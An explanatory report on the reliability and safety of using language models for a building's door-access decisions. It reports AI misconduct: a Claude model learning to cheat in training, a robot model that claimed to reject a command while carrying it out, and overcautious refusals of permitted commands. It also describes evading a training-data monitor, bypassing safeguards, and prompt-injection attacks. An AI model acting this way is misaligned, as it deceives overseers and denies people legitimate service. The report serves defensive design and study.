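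If the cause of broad misalignment lies in the original model, its supplier may be able to protect every version that customers fine-tune. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of internal patterns that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had before fine-tuning. Suppressing them during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, these results cover only one model.

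Most of these experiments used training data known to be harmful. Ordinary maintenance emails are much closer to the benign examples, so they are unlikely to make the assistant malicious. The rates describe answers to questions, so they can't predict how often a door would open when it shouldn't.

A smaller change could still affect the door role. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen fine-tuning datasets and found that every model became less coherent and some became less capable. Deception increased more consistently than other bad behaviours. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave quite differently, and a model with a low overall rate could still have changed a lot in one behaviour. The building's developer therefore can't rely on a general safety score to show that the door role still works.

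Developers can also cause emergent misalignment by accident. Evans described an experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model with close to its standard method, but some programming exercises allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave worse outside programming.

Checking the training data may not catch the problem. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. After practising against the monitor, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately gave Claude the chance to practise, which an outside attacker would rarely have, and Anthropic also has other defences. But the result shows that harmful data can look harmless,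 whether it enters through a supplier's training or a customer's fine-tuning.

The simplest precaution is to use the fine-tuned model only for the building's emails and keep the original for the door. The developer then has to maintain two models, but training on emails can't change decisions about the door.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either form. Anthropic disabled both for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

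Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check customers' nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day.

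A customer who used Fable 5 only to summarise maintenance emails lost access to it when the government acted over its cybersecurity abilities. Customers who depend on a general-purpose model risk being cut off because of concern about an ability they never use. A small classifier trained only to sort door requests would have given the government no such reason to act.

Anthropic's other models were possible substitutes, but to switch safely, customers would have needed prompts and tests for the replacement. Anthropic did not report how many applications stopped working or how many switched. The damage was probably limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few applications could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that developers had used for a year would probably disrupt more applications.

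Using several American suppliers might not fully protect against government action. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration still hadn't published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. The government's request to OpenAI delayed a new model and didn't remove one already in use, but it shows that one government can affect several suppliers within weeks.

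### A different service under the same name

Fable 5 came back with a stricter safeguard. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to detect potentially harmful requests and outputs. It trained a new one that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Every customer got this protection without doing any work, which is consistent with the choke-point argument.

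The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 didn't answer these requests. The system sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

The blog rentierdigital describes a before-and-after test by the benchmarking project BridgeMind. Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and its score for reorganising code fell from 73.6 to 38.4. Most of the drop in debugging occurred because nine of the 12 tasks went to Opus 4.8 and BridgeMind gave each of those a zero, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5 had become worse at debugging. The rerouting shows that a customer could pay for one model and often get another, although 12 tasks are too few to estimate how often.

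Safeguards can also become less strict. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many harmless ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a more precise classifier that cut biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests.

Such changes could unexpectedly affect a block of flats. For example, a water contractor might email the results of a test for legionella, a bacterium that can grow in hot-water tanks. At launch, the biology classifier might have sent that email to a different model from the one the developer had tested. An attacker who knew what triggered a classifier might also include text that triggers it so that a weaker model would handle the request.

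Developers can respond to these changes only if they know about them. Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement that it would make a hidden safeguard visible. The safeguard covered requests about developing advanced language models, and Anthropic called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". The building's application should record which model produced each door decision and call the manager if that model is not the one the developer tested.

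### One service or four

A short outage is easier to analyse than a withdrawal. Suppose the manager adds a fourth role, translating notices, and each available service works 99.5% of the time. The developer can run all four roles on one service or use a separate service for each. The table assumes that separate services fail independently.

| | One shared service | Four independent services |
|---|---|---|
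| All four roles down | 0.5% of the time (44 hours a year) | 0.005^4 of the time (about 0.02 seconds a year) |
| At least one role down | 0.5% (44 hours a year) | 1 − 0.995^4, or about 2% (174 hours a year) |
| Door role down | 0.5% (44 hours a year) | 0.5% (44 hours a year) |
| Downtime added across roles | 175 hours a year | 175 hours a year |

Separating the roles only changes which ones are down at the same time. It doesn't reduce the total downtime, and the door role is down for just as long.

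**One shared service is more reliable when a task needs every role.** For example, the application might translate a request from a visitor who speaks only Portuguese before the door role handles it. If that process used four separate services in turn, it would fail about 2% of the time, compared with 0.5% on a shared service. The manager would also have fewer separate outages to deal with.

**Separate services are safer when one role can make up for the loss of another.** A tenant whose door request fails might use the chat to reach the manager, but only if the chat still works. With separate services, both are down at once only 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

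These benefits depend heavily on the services failing independently. If a tenth of each service's downtime came from a shared cause, such as the building's internet connection, the door and chat roles would be down together for about four and a half hours a year instead of 13 minutes. The developer should therefore look for shared causes before paying for a second supplier. A model bought through a cloud company may still depend on the original supplier, as Fable 5 did.

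Average availability is also a poor guide to rare, long interruptions. A service with 99.5% availability is down for about 44 hours a year, but Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days, about ten times as long. A manager might be able to operate the door by hand for an evening, but not for that long.

### Fixed versions, tests and fallbacks

The developer can reduce the risk of unannounced model changes, which David C warned about, by using a fixed model version where the supplier offers one. The weights then stay the same until the developer chooses to update.

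Even if the developer uses a fixed version of the model, the supplier may still change the classifiers around it or withdraw it. An old version may also lack newer protections against prompt injection. Running an open model on the building's own computer would prevent a supplier from changing or removing it, but the developer would then have to secure and maintain it without the supplier's help.

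**Testing every role after a change** can reveal problems that a test of the updated role would miss. After a change meant to improve email summaries, the developer should test the chat and door roles too. A serious fault may appear only occasionally, so the number of tests matters. If an update made the assistant wrongly admit 2% of unauthorised visitors, a test with 50 randomly chosen unauthorised visitors would miss the fault 36% of the time, since 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36. The developer would need 149 cases to bring that chance below 5%. Meeting the same threshold for a fault that occurs at a rate p takes roughly 3/p cases, or about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

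Preparing these tests takes more work than running them, because someone has to decide the right answer for each case. The door role is easier to score than chat, since a program can compare "unlock" or "keep locked" with the correct decision. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used language models to judge open-ended answers and acknowledges that these models can misread intent or miss subtle cases. The developer can also give the old and new versions the same door requests and review only the cases where their decisions differ. For the first week, the new version could process real requests without controlling the lock.

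The tests also need hostile messages, because a new version may do better with residents and worse with someone impersonating the lift engineer.

A **fallback** is what the application uses when the model is unavailable. The simplest fallback for the door doesn't need a language model. Residents could use keys or a keypad, and visitors could call someone who can let them in. People inside must always be able to get out without the assistant. The keypad and phone line should also work without an internet connection, because a lost connection may be why the model is unavailable.

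A second model can handle more varied requests, but it needs its own prompts and tests, and perhaps an account with another supplier, which may also receive residents' personal information. The second model must follow the same permission rules as the first, or an attacker could benefit from causing an outage. Bommasani and colleagues noted that attackers might overload a model's supplier with requests that need an unusual amount of computation.

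The developer also has to test the fallback regularly. If the main service is down 0.5% of the time and an untested fallback works for only half of that time, the door role is unavailable for about 22 hours a year. An independent fallback that works 99.5% of the time would reduce this to about 13 minutes. To test it, the manager can switch off the main service on a quiet afternoon and check that a resident, an expected contractor and someone playing a paramedic can all get in.

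## Whether a general model is reliable enough for safety decisions

The assistant will make some mistakes in its door role even if nobody attacks it, changes its model or cuts off the service. A supplier's figure of 99% accuracy, even if true, is an average. The model could still decide the same request differently on different days, or make all its errors about one kind of visitor.

### What average accuracy leaves out

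In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Three of their distinctions matter for safety decisions.

| Property | What it means | How a model with 99% accuracy can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same request gets the same decision every time | It admits a resident on Monday and refuses the same request on Tuesday |
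| Calibrated confidence | Decisions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time | It reports 99.9% confidence in every decision, including the wrong ones |
| Safe behaviour in rare cases | Unusual requests don't lead to severe errors | It refuses every paramedic |

An assistant can be perfectly consistent on a request and still always get it wrong. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. An assistant that always gets the same 90% of requests right and the other 10% wrong scores 1 on every request, including those it gets wrong. An assistant with a 90% chance of being right on each request has the same overall accuracy but scores 0.64.

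If an assistant that controls a door has a 10% chance of wrongly admitting a stranger on each attempt, a stranger who makes five independent attempts has a 1 − 0.9^5 = 41% chance of getting in. Repeating a request doesn't help the stranger if the assistant always responds to that kind of request in the same way, although a stranger who finds one of its mistakes can use it every time. The developer can also find those mistakes by testing each kind of request once, and can then write rules to correct them.

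Good confidence scores would let the application send doubtful cases to the manager, but calibration alone isn't enough. A model that reports 99% confidence in every decision and is right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet the manager can't tell which decisions to review. The scores also need to be lower for wrong decisions than for right ones, a property called discrimination.

Rare cases barely affect an average. If the door receives 10,000 requests a year and 20 come from paramedics, a model that refuses all 20 and gets everything else right is 99.8% accurate. An average also gives refusing a paramedic the same weight as refusing a pizza delivery. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues exclude the severity of failures from their overall reliability score.

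Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and 165 general research tasks. Each model attempted each task five times, with the adjustable randomness in its output turned off where possible. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Many models were also sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions.

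Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were mild, though wrong charges and refunds remained common. The study covers only two sets of tasks and no deliberate attacks, and newer models may do better. Its results support running each door test several times, in several wordings, before trusting a single score.

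How reliable a model must be in a given role also depends on whether someone checks its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, but is unacceptable if it acts alone. A tenant can question a strange answer about bin day, but nobody reviews an unlock command before the door opens unless the developer adds that step.

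### Rules and tasks that pile up in one context

If all three roles share a context, the model has to follow the rules for chat, email summaries and door decisions at once. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured how well models follow long lists of rules. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as required words, forbidden words and an exact number of paragraphs, and a program checked every rule. The table gives the share of essays that followed all their rules.

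| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some decline is unavoidable, because more rules give a model more chances to break one. But none of Sonnet 5's essays were perfect at 80 rules, whereas about 60% (0.938^8) would have been if it had followed each rule as reliably as it did in the 10-rule test, and independently of the others. The rules may also have become harder to satisfy together, since an essay has to fit all the required words within a length limit. An essay failed if it missed a single required word, so models that scored zero may still have followed most of the rules.

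*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) isolated the effect of the number of rules by making each rule trivial. Each one required GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, and longer lists lowered that rate. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so this result is a poor guide to current ones, but a developer could use the method to measure the limit of the model they plan to use.

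How a developer checks the answers also matters. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), one of the studies Kutomanov reviews, used up to ten compatible instructions. With ten, a program found that 21.3% of answers followed every instruction, while a language model acting as judge put the figure at 65.7%.

Unrelated tasks in the same prompt can also make a model less likely to follow an instruction. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models writing tasks with a formatting instruction, which they followed 86% to 89% of the time. Adding trivia, arithmetic or a news summary to the prompt lowered that rate by 1 to 20 percentage points. The rate fell most for instructions that applied at the end of the answer and little for prohibitions such as "use no commas". If the same pattern holds for door rules, a model may be more likely to miss "call the manager after admitting a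 contractor" than "never reveal who is away".

Highlighting the instruction and repeating a reminder at the end raised compliance to 90–100%. However, those prompts also left out the original writing task, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the model less to do.

Earlier conversation can have a similar effect. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) defines task interference as how much worse a model performs when its conversation history concerns a different task than when it concerns the current one. This comparison can exaggerate the harm, because a history of the same task provides useful examples. A door request in a new context would have neither the distraction nor the examples. In long agent tasks, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. Part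 of the drop may be because later steps were harder.

### A robot with five safety rules

The closest experiment to the door decision involves a humanoid robot working near people. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave four language models five safety rules. For example, the robot had to limit its speed to 30% if a person was within a metre, and stop if they were within half a metre. Each model handled simulated sensor readings and 100 commands per session, some of which urged it to ignore the rules.

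The researchers ran five sessions with the full conversation history and five with a shortened history that kept recent messages and a summary of older ones. The safety rules stayed in the prompt throughout.

| Model | Violations in 500 commands, full history | Violations in 500 commands, short history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
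| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 |

Models with few violations didn't always make good decisions. When an operator asked for 60% speed with a person 0.85 metres away, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the sensors and then refused to move, although the rules allowed 30%. In a later simulation, a larger Qwen model had no violations but refused 62% of commands outright. Similarly, a model deciding who may enter a building could keep out every intruder while also refusing most residents.

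GPT-4o-mini also kept refusing commands for up to eight turns after a disconnected camera had reconnected. The shortened history eliminated this problem but nearly doubled the model's violations, perhaps because it removed early examples of the correct sensor checks. In one case, the model wrote that it had rejected a command while the robot moved at the requested speed. The building's developer should therefore test the command that reaches the lock rather than the model's explanation of it.

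Bajrami and colleagues recommend enforcing exact limits with deterministic checks and reserving language models for judgements that are hard to program, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first. They argue that a model that can't stay within a numerical limit can't be trusted with vaguer goals. That inference needs testing, because their experiment covered only numerical rules, and a model might handle numbers badly but still judge situations well. The models they tested were small or inexpensive, so stronger ones might commit fewer violations. They also object that the models took seconds to respond, which is a serious problem for a moving robot but less so for a door.

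### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model in the door role sometimes doesn't know enough to decide and needs to call the manager. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures a related tendency to guess in its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

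The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about three wrong answers. A model that answers 50 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives five or six. The first model makes fewer errors but is less likely to decline when it doesn't know the answer. The developer needs both figures, because a model that guesses wrong at the door can let in a stranger, whereas if it says it doesn't know, the manager can be called.

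The test measures knowledge from a model's training, whereas most facts about the door would be in the context. Eliav tested that situation with invented reference documents of up to about 512,000 tokens. None of the five models made up an answer to any of 5,760 questions about facts missing from the documents. But some models also declined to answer questions whose answers were in the document. When asked to confirm a false statement about the document, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of the time with the shortest document and 79% with the longest. A very long residents' file could therefore lead the assistant to turn away people who are listed in it.

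### The advice for industrial control systems

On 3 December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies published guidance on operational technology. Its definition of safety covers physical harm, and the agencies concluded that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments.

CISA and its partners argue against using LLMs for safety decisions mainly because of reliability. They warn that AI may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions alone, and that it can give operators plausible but false information. They also note that developers usually build randomness into LLM output, so the same input can produce different responses. Other concerns include slow responses and the difficulty of explaining or auditing a decision. The agencies list prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk, so their objections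 to LLMs apply even without an attack.

The guidance divides networks into levels. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, which range from sensors and local controllers to supervision of a whole site, while LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, the business networks. The agencies therefore don't oppose all AI near physical equipment. One of their examples is a small predictive model that helps a controller maintain a known safe state, although they warn that such models can become less accurate as conditions change.

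The guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure. Most blocks of flats aren't critical infrastructure, even though the definition of operational technology includes their access-control systems. The agencies' conclusion is an expert judgement, not an experimental result, and it concerns only safety decisions. It doesn't rule out using an LLM to summarise maintenance emails or to advise a person who then decides. The agencies recommend human involvement in critical decisions and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

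### What functional-safety engineers would ask

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on active systems working correctly, such as a sensor and controller that shut down an overheating reactor. The main general standard is IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010. A developer wouldn't normally need to certify a street-door lock to this standard, but it has a clear rule for software that performs both safety functions and other functions. Engineers must treat all of that software as safety-related unless the design ensures that failures of the other functions can't harm the safety functions.

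This rule would bring the building assistant's whole shared model under safety requirements by default. An update meant to improve email summaries would need the same scrutiny as a change to the door role. An assessment guide by the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, also calls for safety requirements that are precise and testable. A requirement such as "open if the code is valid and the visit is booked for this hour" meets that standard, but "admit people with a good reason" doesn't.

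Some industrial controllers run both ordinary process control and safety functions, according to a presentation by the 61508 Association (2023). Depending on the product, they may have separate inputs and outputs, separate processors of different designs, and separate safety communications. Independent bodies certify these controllers, although fully combined designs are still uncommon.

A developer could provide some of the same evidence for a shared language model. The application's code can show that each door request has its own context and that no other role can change the request's data. Tests can show that a flood of emails doesn't delay the door role if that role has reserved capacity. If the model's weights are also fixed, the email role could then fail without affecting the door role.

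This evidence would show that the roles don't interfere with each other, but not that the door decisions are correct. Even with this evidence, a second request to the same model wouldn't be an independent safety check, because both requests would use the same weights.

The model would have to meet the standard's other requirements. Lundteigen (2026), a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, states in the course text *Functional Safety* that the standard's 2010 edition doesn't permit AI. Lundteigen explains that training data specify an AI system's behaviour only implicitly, that engineers can't review its code as they would ordinary code, and that its behaviour may be hard to predict.

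This position could change. Lundteigen writes that many engineers in the 1980s doubted whether programmable controllers could perform safety functions, because software seemed opaque and easy to alter. Industry then developed methods for using them safely, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety in 2024, and work on a formal standard is under way.

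Until then, a developer can leave safety to a separate system and treat the model as an ordinary controller. *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, a page by the industrial controls maker Omron, summarises the conditions IEC 61508 sets for this. The designers must assume a dangerous failure rate above 10^-5 per hour, or more than one failure in about 11 years, and show that the controller fails no more often than they assumed. They must also identify the controller's reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures and keep the controller separate from the safety system.

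Showing through testing alone that the model has a lower rate of dangerous failures would take a long time. If these failures occur at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^-5 per hour requires about 300,000 hours without one. That is 34 years at one door, or one year at 34 doors, and the count might have to restart after an update. Even then, the result would apply only to visitors like those in the test.

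### When AI outperforms professionals

An imperfect general-purpose model can still improve on the people who currently make a decision. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* on 22 October. The study tested MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to diagnose patients. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

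These results count against the blanket claim that systems built on general-purpose models are too inaccurate for important decisions. The building's manager should likewise compare the assistant with the existing arrangement, such as a tired concierge or residents who hold the door for anyone carrying a parcel. If people make the wrong decision 5% of the time, an assistant with a 2% error rate would be an improvement, provided its errors are no more harmful than theirs.

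But the study measured accuracy on cases that nobody had written to deceive the system. Patients usually want a correct diagnosis, whereas a burglar wants a wrong decision. Let a be the share of door requests that come from attackers, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates for ordinary and hostile requests. The average error rate is

(1 − a)e₁ + a·e₂.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile and the model gets 0.1% of ordinary requests wrong. Its average accuracy is just over 99.9% if it blocks every hostile request and 99.89% if it allows them all. An ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to detect this difference of about 0.01 percentage points.

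A trick that fools a widely used model may work in every application that uses the model the same way, whereas one that fools a person may fail on someone else. The developer therefore needs to measure the error rate for hostile requests separately, using testers who can adapt their approach after each refusal.

### How the EU AI Act treats a built-in model

The EU's AI Act regulates a general-purpose model separately from the systems that developers build with it. The model's supplier must tell those developers about the model's capabilities and limits. A developer who builds the model into a high-risk system and sells that system under their own name must meet the requirements for the whole system. These include appropriate accuracy, consistent performance and resistance to outsiders who try to manipulate its outputs, so a high average score alone wouldn't be enough.

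The high-risk category covers a list of uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. It also covers AI safety components in certain products, such as lifts, that need independent assessment under EU law. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for this category, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

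An ordinary street-door lock isn't on the list, so the building assistant might fall outside the high-risk category. Adding a camera that identifies people by their faces as they approach could put it in that category.

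## Training or restricting a model to one task

A developer who doesn't trust a general-purpose model in the door role might try to narrow it to that one task. If a visitor asks the door role to write computer code, there are three reasons the model might not do it.

A model that handles visitors' requests at a door can be limited to that task in several ways. A small classifier trained only to sort door requests can't write code, however the visitor asks. Another model may be able to write code but be trained to decline. It has to recognise the request first, so a visitor may succeed with wording that the training didn't cover. A third model may have only an instruction in its context to deal with nothing but the door. The visitor's words enter the same context and may override the instruction.

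All three restrictions help against attempts to make the model do a different job. They help much less against a stranger who claims to be the lift engineer, because letting in lift engineers is part of the door role's job.

### Telling a model to stay on topic

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well instructions alone keep a model to its purpose, using 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for bank customers and one for medical appointments. The instructions listed what each assistant should and shouldn't answer, explained how to resist prompt injection and gave examples of good refusals.

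Each assistant received 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 factual questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the unrelated questions to look relevant, so a maths problem might be phrased as a query about appointment times. The table shows some of the results in English.

| Model | Wrongly refused relevant questions | Refused plain unrelated questions | Refused disguised unrelated questions |
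|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 26.9% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 1.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.4% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the relevant questions, although it otherwise appeared well protected. Only Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all three measures. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The good scores also applied to only one kind of disguise. Using another disguise, which they did not publish, the researchers got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside the assistant's purpose.

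Answering a disguised unrelated question made Llama-3.3 more likely to answer another unrelated question. As a human-resources assistant, it initially refused 99.6% of the plain unrelated questions and 68.9% of the disguised ones. Immediately after answering a disguised question, it refused only 53.0% of the plain questions and 2.8% of the disguised ones. Starting a new context for each visitor would prevent this effect from carrying over from one visitor to the next.

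Reminding a model of its original instructions can help it refuse disguised questions, but the effect on relevant questions varies between models. Lei and colleagues added a line after each question telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its original instructions. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still answered 98.3% of relevant ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 37.3% to 93.8%, but the share of relevant questions it answered fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. Step-by-step reasoning also had inconsistent effects, lowering the refusal rate for disguised questions from 17.5% to 3.9% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 but raising it from 24.0% to 93.1% in the 30-billion-parameter version.

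An assistant harms no one by answering an unrelated physics question, but the researchers treat such answers as a warning sign because they think a model that can't recognise an obviously unrelated question can't be trusted with subtler rules. That is plausible, but they did not test whether the models that failed also broke rules with serious consequences. A model with a high score might also fail to turn away someone posing as a lift engineer.

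### Training a model to decline

Training can make a model's refusals more dependable than instructions can, at least for the kinds of request included in the training. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on small open models in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. In one test, they allowed Mistral-7B to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising and judging whether a review was positive. They used maths problems and program-like calculations as the training examples of forbidden requests, then tried other forbidden requests, including general ones such as asking for a recipe.

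| Method | Wrongly refused allowed tasks | Refused kinds of request used in training | Refused new kinds of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning trains the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to forbidden requests. Preference training uses pairs of replies and rewards the model for favoring the better one. Circuit breakers alter the model's internal processing so that forbidden requests no longer produce the patterns that lead to an answer. A probe is a small, separate classifier that allows or blocks an answer based on the model's internal patterns.

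The fine-tuned model refused nearly all the forbidden requests that resembled its training examples, but it refused fewer of the new kinds than the model with only an instruction. The figures varied widely between tasks, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Testing only the requests used in training could still mislead a developer. If the door model had learned to decline requests for poems and recipes, the developer would also need to test it on code, translation and anything else a visitor might try.

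Yunis and colleagues suggest that gaps remain because fine-tuning and preference training mainly changed how the model processed the end of its input, which left what they call "cracks" for an attacker to exploit. Circuit breakers changed how it processed the whole input and held up better against hostile prompts, but were difficult to tune. When the forbidden examples were more varied, ordinary fine-tuning worked best, and most methods needed only about 128 examples.

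The probe and the circuit breakers require access to the model's internals, so a developer would have to use an open model. None of these methods is designed to remove the forbidden abilities, so an attacker who gets past the refusal may still be able to use them.

### Jatmo: leaving out instruction-following

Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, tried to avoid the problem by using a model that had never learned to follow general instructions. Suppliers usually train a language model in stages. The first produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to do what its input asks. Jatmo skips that second stage and trains the base model for one task instead. For the building's maintenance emails, the method would work like this:

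1. The developer collects a few hundred ordinary emails, none of them from an attacker.
2. A capable general-purpose model, called the teacher, receives each email with an instruction to summarise it.
3. The developer fine-tunes a base model on the emails and the teacher's summaries, leaving out the instruction.
4. In use, the application sends the new model only the email.

An ordinary application for summarizing emails runs M(P + D), where M is a general-purpose model, P is the developer's instruction and D is the email. M has learned to follow instructions, so it may follow one in D. Jatmo runs F(D), where F is a new model that has learned only to summarize emails.

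The researchers built seven Jatmo models from davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, each for a single task such as translation, summarising news or detecting abusive comments. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher model and at most 400 training examples per task. They then inserted instructions to output only the word "HACKED" at the start, middle or end of each input. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. The Jatmo models' output quality was within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

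Four hundred examples is far fewer than the 10,000 to 100,000 in the earlier rule of thumb for adapting a small model. Some tasks needed even fewer, and ten were enough for summarising product reviews. Where no data existed, GPT-4 could generate the inputs. Models trained on 800 generated examples came within 4% of the teacher's quality if GPT-4 had one real example to imitate. Without one, the news model did worse because the generated articles differed from real ones in style, format and length. Generated maintenance emails might likewise be tidier than the ones contractors send.

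The new model can also learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher classifies a forged letterhead as genuine, its answers will train the new model to do the same. Jatmo therefore offers protection against injected instructions but does not provide an independent check on the teacher's answers.

Each prompt needs its own model, which rules out open-ended chat. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues later proposed structured queries, a more general approach that keeps the developer's prompt separate from outside data.

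### The December 2025 re-test

Jatmo's near-perfect results were not repeated in a later study, *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. Suri and McCrae (2025) used the method to train three other base models to summarise sets of three beauty-product reviews. They then attacked the models with a modified version of HOUYI, a program that combines and varies parts of an attack. They used 72 prompts to try to make the models add "pwned" to their summaries and another 72 to try to make them give the current date.

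| Model | Similarity to reference summaries (0 to 1) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, Jatmo | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Jatmo | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5 4B, Jatmo | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 100% |

Every attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded, even though it had been fine-tuned on the same reviews. So training for one task gave no visible protection to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Starting from a base model helped a good deal but didn't make the models immune.

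Suri and McCrae attribute the remaining successes to base models' training on web text, which includes many tutorials and other instructions. Words such as "append" and "ignore" still had some effect. Mentioning Python or a script sometimes made a model produce code instead of a summary, and instructions in other languages also worked. A base model without instruction tuning can therefore still follow instructions, though it has had less training in doing so.

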